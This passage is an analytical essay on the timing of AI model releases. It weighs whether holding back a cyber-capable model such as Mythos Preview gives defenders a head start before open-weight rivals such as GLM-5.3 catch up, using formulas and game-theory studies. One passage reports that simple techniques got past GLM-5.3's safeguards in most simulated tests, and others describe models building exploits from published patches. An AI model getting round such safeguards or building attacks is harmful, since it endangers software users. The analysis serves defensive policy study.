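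However, this result probably overstates the benefit of holding when rivals release openly. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but the release of a strong open-weight model can supply every group at once. Opportunistic attackers can download it too, if they can run it or find someone to host it, and the original laboratory can then do much less to prevent their misuse by withholding its own model.

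### How a nearby substitute reduces the value of a hold

Commey also calculates the chance that a hold gives defenders an exclusive head start. The selected defenders must put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory releases the model. If protection takes 1/μ months on average, a substitute takes 1/λ months on average and the hold lasts τ months, then

chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

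Suppose that protection takes three months on average, that a successful head start prevents $100 million of damage, and that each month of holding costs the public $10 million in lost uses of the model. These figures are invented to show what happens as the expected date of the substitute moves closer.

| Average wait for a substitute | Chance of a head start with a six-month hold | Net benefit of a six-month hold | Best length of hold | Net benefit at the best length |
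|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 80% | $20 million | 3.2 months | $30 million |
| 12 months | 73% | $13 million | 2.9 months | $27 million |
| 6 months | 63% | $3 million | 2.4 months | $23 million |
| 3 months | 49% | −$11 million | 1.8 months | $17 million |
| 1 month | 25% | −$35 million | 0.9 months | $8 million |

A six-month hold becomes harmful rather than worthwhile as a rival's substitute gets closer to release, but a shorter hold still has some value. If the substitute is three months away on average, holding the model forever raises the chance that defenders get a head start from 49% to only 50%. If defenders instead cut the average time they need from three months to six weeks, the chance rises to about 67%. When a rival will soon release a substitute, helping defenders work faster therefore achieves much more than extending the hold.

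The formula understates the benefit of a hold in two ways. It assumes a substitute is equally likely to arrive on any day, whereas open-weight models have followed closed ones after a fairly regular lag. If the substitute were known to arrive in exactly six months, a six-month hold would have an 86% chance of providing a head start, instead of 63%. The formula also counts protection that arrives even a day late as worthless, though a late fix still prevents later attacks.

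### A race between attackers and defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond. The laboratory moves first by choosing how many weeks defenders will have its new model to themselves. Attackers keep using the previous model during those weeks.

Defenders and attackers then race over each security flaw. Defenders must find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit, a working attack that uses it. They can also work backwards from a shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

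Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Mythos Preview show why the defenders' extra steps matter. The weekly chance of success is 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping takes one week. A step with a weekly chance of p takes 1/p weeks on average, so if both sides have Mythos Preview,

attackers' time = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

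defenders' time = 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

The attackers are ready about three weeks before the patch ships. If they have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, their chances fall to 22% and 14% and they need 11.7 weeks, so the patch ships before they are ready. This simple comparison leaves out attacks based on shipped patches, which the full game includes.

In the full game, when both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale) and the defenders' score barely changed, from −13.8 to −13.2. When only the defenders had Mythos Preview, their score improved to −9.5 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no such advantage, because both sides still have the old one.

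For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best early-access window for defenders is 24 weeks when attackers and defenders compete over two flaws, and 12 weeks when they compete over one. They don't present either figure as a precise recommendation. They chose the penalty for delay themselves because no public data exist, and they used GPT-5.1 to simulate a panel of five security experts that estimated the chances of success from benchmark results. The general case for early access is more robust, since some period of it was best in 80% to 95% of cases when they varied the uncertain estimates.

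Landolt and colleagues leave rival laboratories out of their game and defer them to future work. This is a serious omission here because, in the game, attackers get a better model only when the laboratory decides to release one. If a rival publishes an equally good model in week 15 of a 24-week hold, the defenders lose their advantage that week, and the remaining nine weeks mostly add to the downsides of delay. The laboratory can restore the advantage only by giving defenders something better.

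Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory's own interests may lead it to hold a model too briefly, because delay is expensive, while Commey warns that they may lead it to restrict a model too much, because controlled access brings in revenue. Both can be right, because a company that sells a model only to approved customers avoids some of the cost of delay.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

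Anthropic's staff were most worried that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason Anthropic offered the model to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. The programme aimed to find and patch flaws before users of the next generation of models could find them, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

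Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Glasswing, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That count is weak evidence of how many users were safer as a result. Mozilla's fixes to its Firefox browser are better evidence of protection. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox flaws, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

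Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people doubted the restriction was necessary, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month Glasswing began, so attackers may have had a partial substitute within weeks. But GPT-5.5 is closed, so OpenAI can monitor its use and withdraw it. Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

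### GLM-5.3 catches up

Z.ai provided an open-weight substitute, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai announced the model in mid-August and released its weights about two weeks later.

Anthropic's researchers tested several models on 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal benchmark for building exploits. GLM-5.3 achieved a full exploit in 4% of trials, against 6% for Mythos Preview (quoted in Willison, 2026). Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. With success rates this low, the difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be chance unless Anthropic ran many trials per task. The change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 matters more, because it suggests that open-weight models gained this ability within about two months.

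It also weakens Uren's argument as it stood in June. At that time, the best open-weight models were close to closed ones on many tasks, but GLM-5.2 couldn't do what had most worried Anthropic about Mythos Preview. By September, his argument was much stronger.

Other tests give a mixed picture of how close GLM-5.3 came. The scores come from different developers' own runs, so small differences mean little.

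| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
| CyberGym, a test on known flaws in real software | 84.5% | 83.1% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, a test of building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

The Mythos 5 scores in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* suggest that Anthropic's vetted partners still had an advantage. By the time GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview, they could use its stronger successor, Mythos 5. If the advantage over attackers matters more than the absolute level of ability, as Landolt and colleagues found, a series of holds can keep helping defenders even though rivals eventually match each model, but only defenders inside the programme benefit.

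*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases Epoch AI's estimate of the gap on GLM-5.3's score on an index of cyber ability. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, for which AISI had less data. The two institutes used different tests, so the difference between the July and October estimates doesn't show that the gap widened.

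Both estimates exceed the 93-day lag in general ability that Raschka found for open-weight models in early December, so defenders may have somewhat longer to prepare than one would expect from general benchmarks. But a model that is months behind can still be useful to an attacker. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

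A substitute may also have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, benefits from a comparison that makes a competitor look unsafe. Even strong safeguards, though, would not have stopped a determined user who had downloaded GLM-5.3's weights.

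### Whether the head start was long enough

Mythos Preview's partners had just over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and nearly five before its weights came out. Later events suggest this wasn't enough time to finish the work. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun calling "Black October". Emergency responders were under strain, though Lambert thought this could be a sign of "the system working", since more people were patching software.

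Defenders can also lose their head start after fixing a flaw, because GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this for six Firefox releases. Mozilla's 271 fixes therefore protected Firefox users only once the updates reached them.

None of this shows how many attacks Glasswing prevented. October's disclosures might have been worse without it, and some may have resulted from defenders' own searches. Commey argues that measuring a head start requires records of which defenders got access, how long they took to deploy protection and when adversaries found substitutes. Even Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced in July to pass AI-discovered flaws to the people who can fix them, gave no repair times at its launch.

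### Whether open rivals shorten closed holds

Open releases could also push closed laboratories to shorten their holds. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear that AI models will become commodities if open ones stay good enough at a fraction of the price. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison. If a closed model normally has 93 days on the market before an open-weight model matches it, holding it for an extra 30 days removes about a third of that time, assuming the rival's schedule stays the same.

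This gives closed developers a strong reason to hurry, but in 2026 several of them evidently still waited longer to release the models that worried them most. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and later paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI decided that Astra needed stronger safeguards. The delay to GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence because the government asked for it. In August, Axios observed that some American laboratories were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead.

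They might have held those models even longer without open rivals, so these cases don't rule out competitive pressure. That pressure may also have affected ordinary models, which closed laboratories have been releasing more often.

Competition may also encourage companies to withhold a dangerous ability instead of a whole model. Anthropic rerouted Fable 5's cybersecurity requests, so it could earn money from most of the new model's abilities while restricting the one that worried it. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable models to build exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

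Closed developers' caution may have influenced open ones, too. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners, an approach that the reporters Baptista and Chen compared to Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying open weights. eWeek reports that Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

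Z.ai's two-week delay mattered more as a precedent than as protection. In the worked example above, where protection takes three months on average and a substitute is six months away, a two-week hold gives defenders only about a 15% chance of finishing first. Z.ai's partners could improve on that if they worked much faster.

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 invitation-only after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, which suggests that open rivals cannot force closed laboratories to end their holds. Anthropic may have thought Mythos 5.1 was still far enough ahead of GLM-5.3 for the restriction to be worthwhile.
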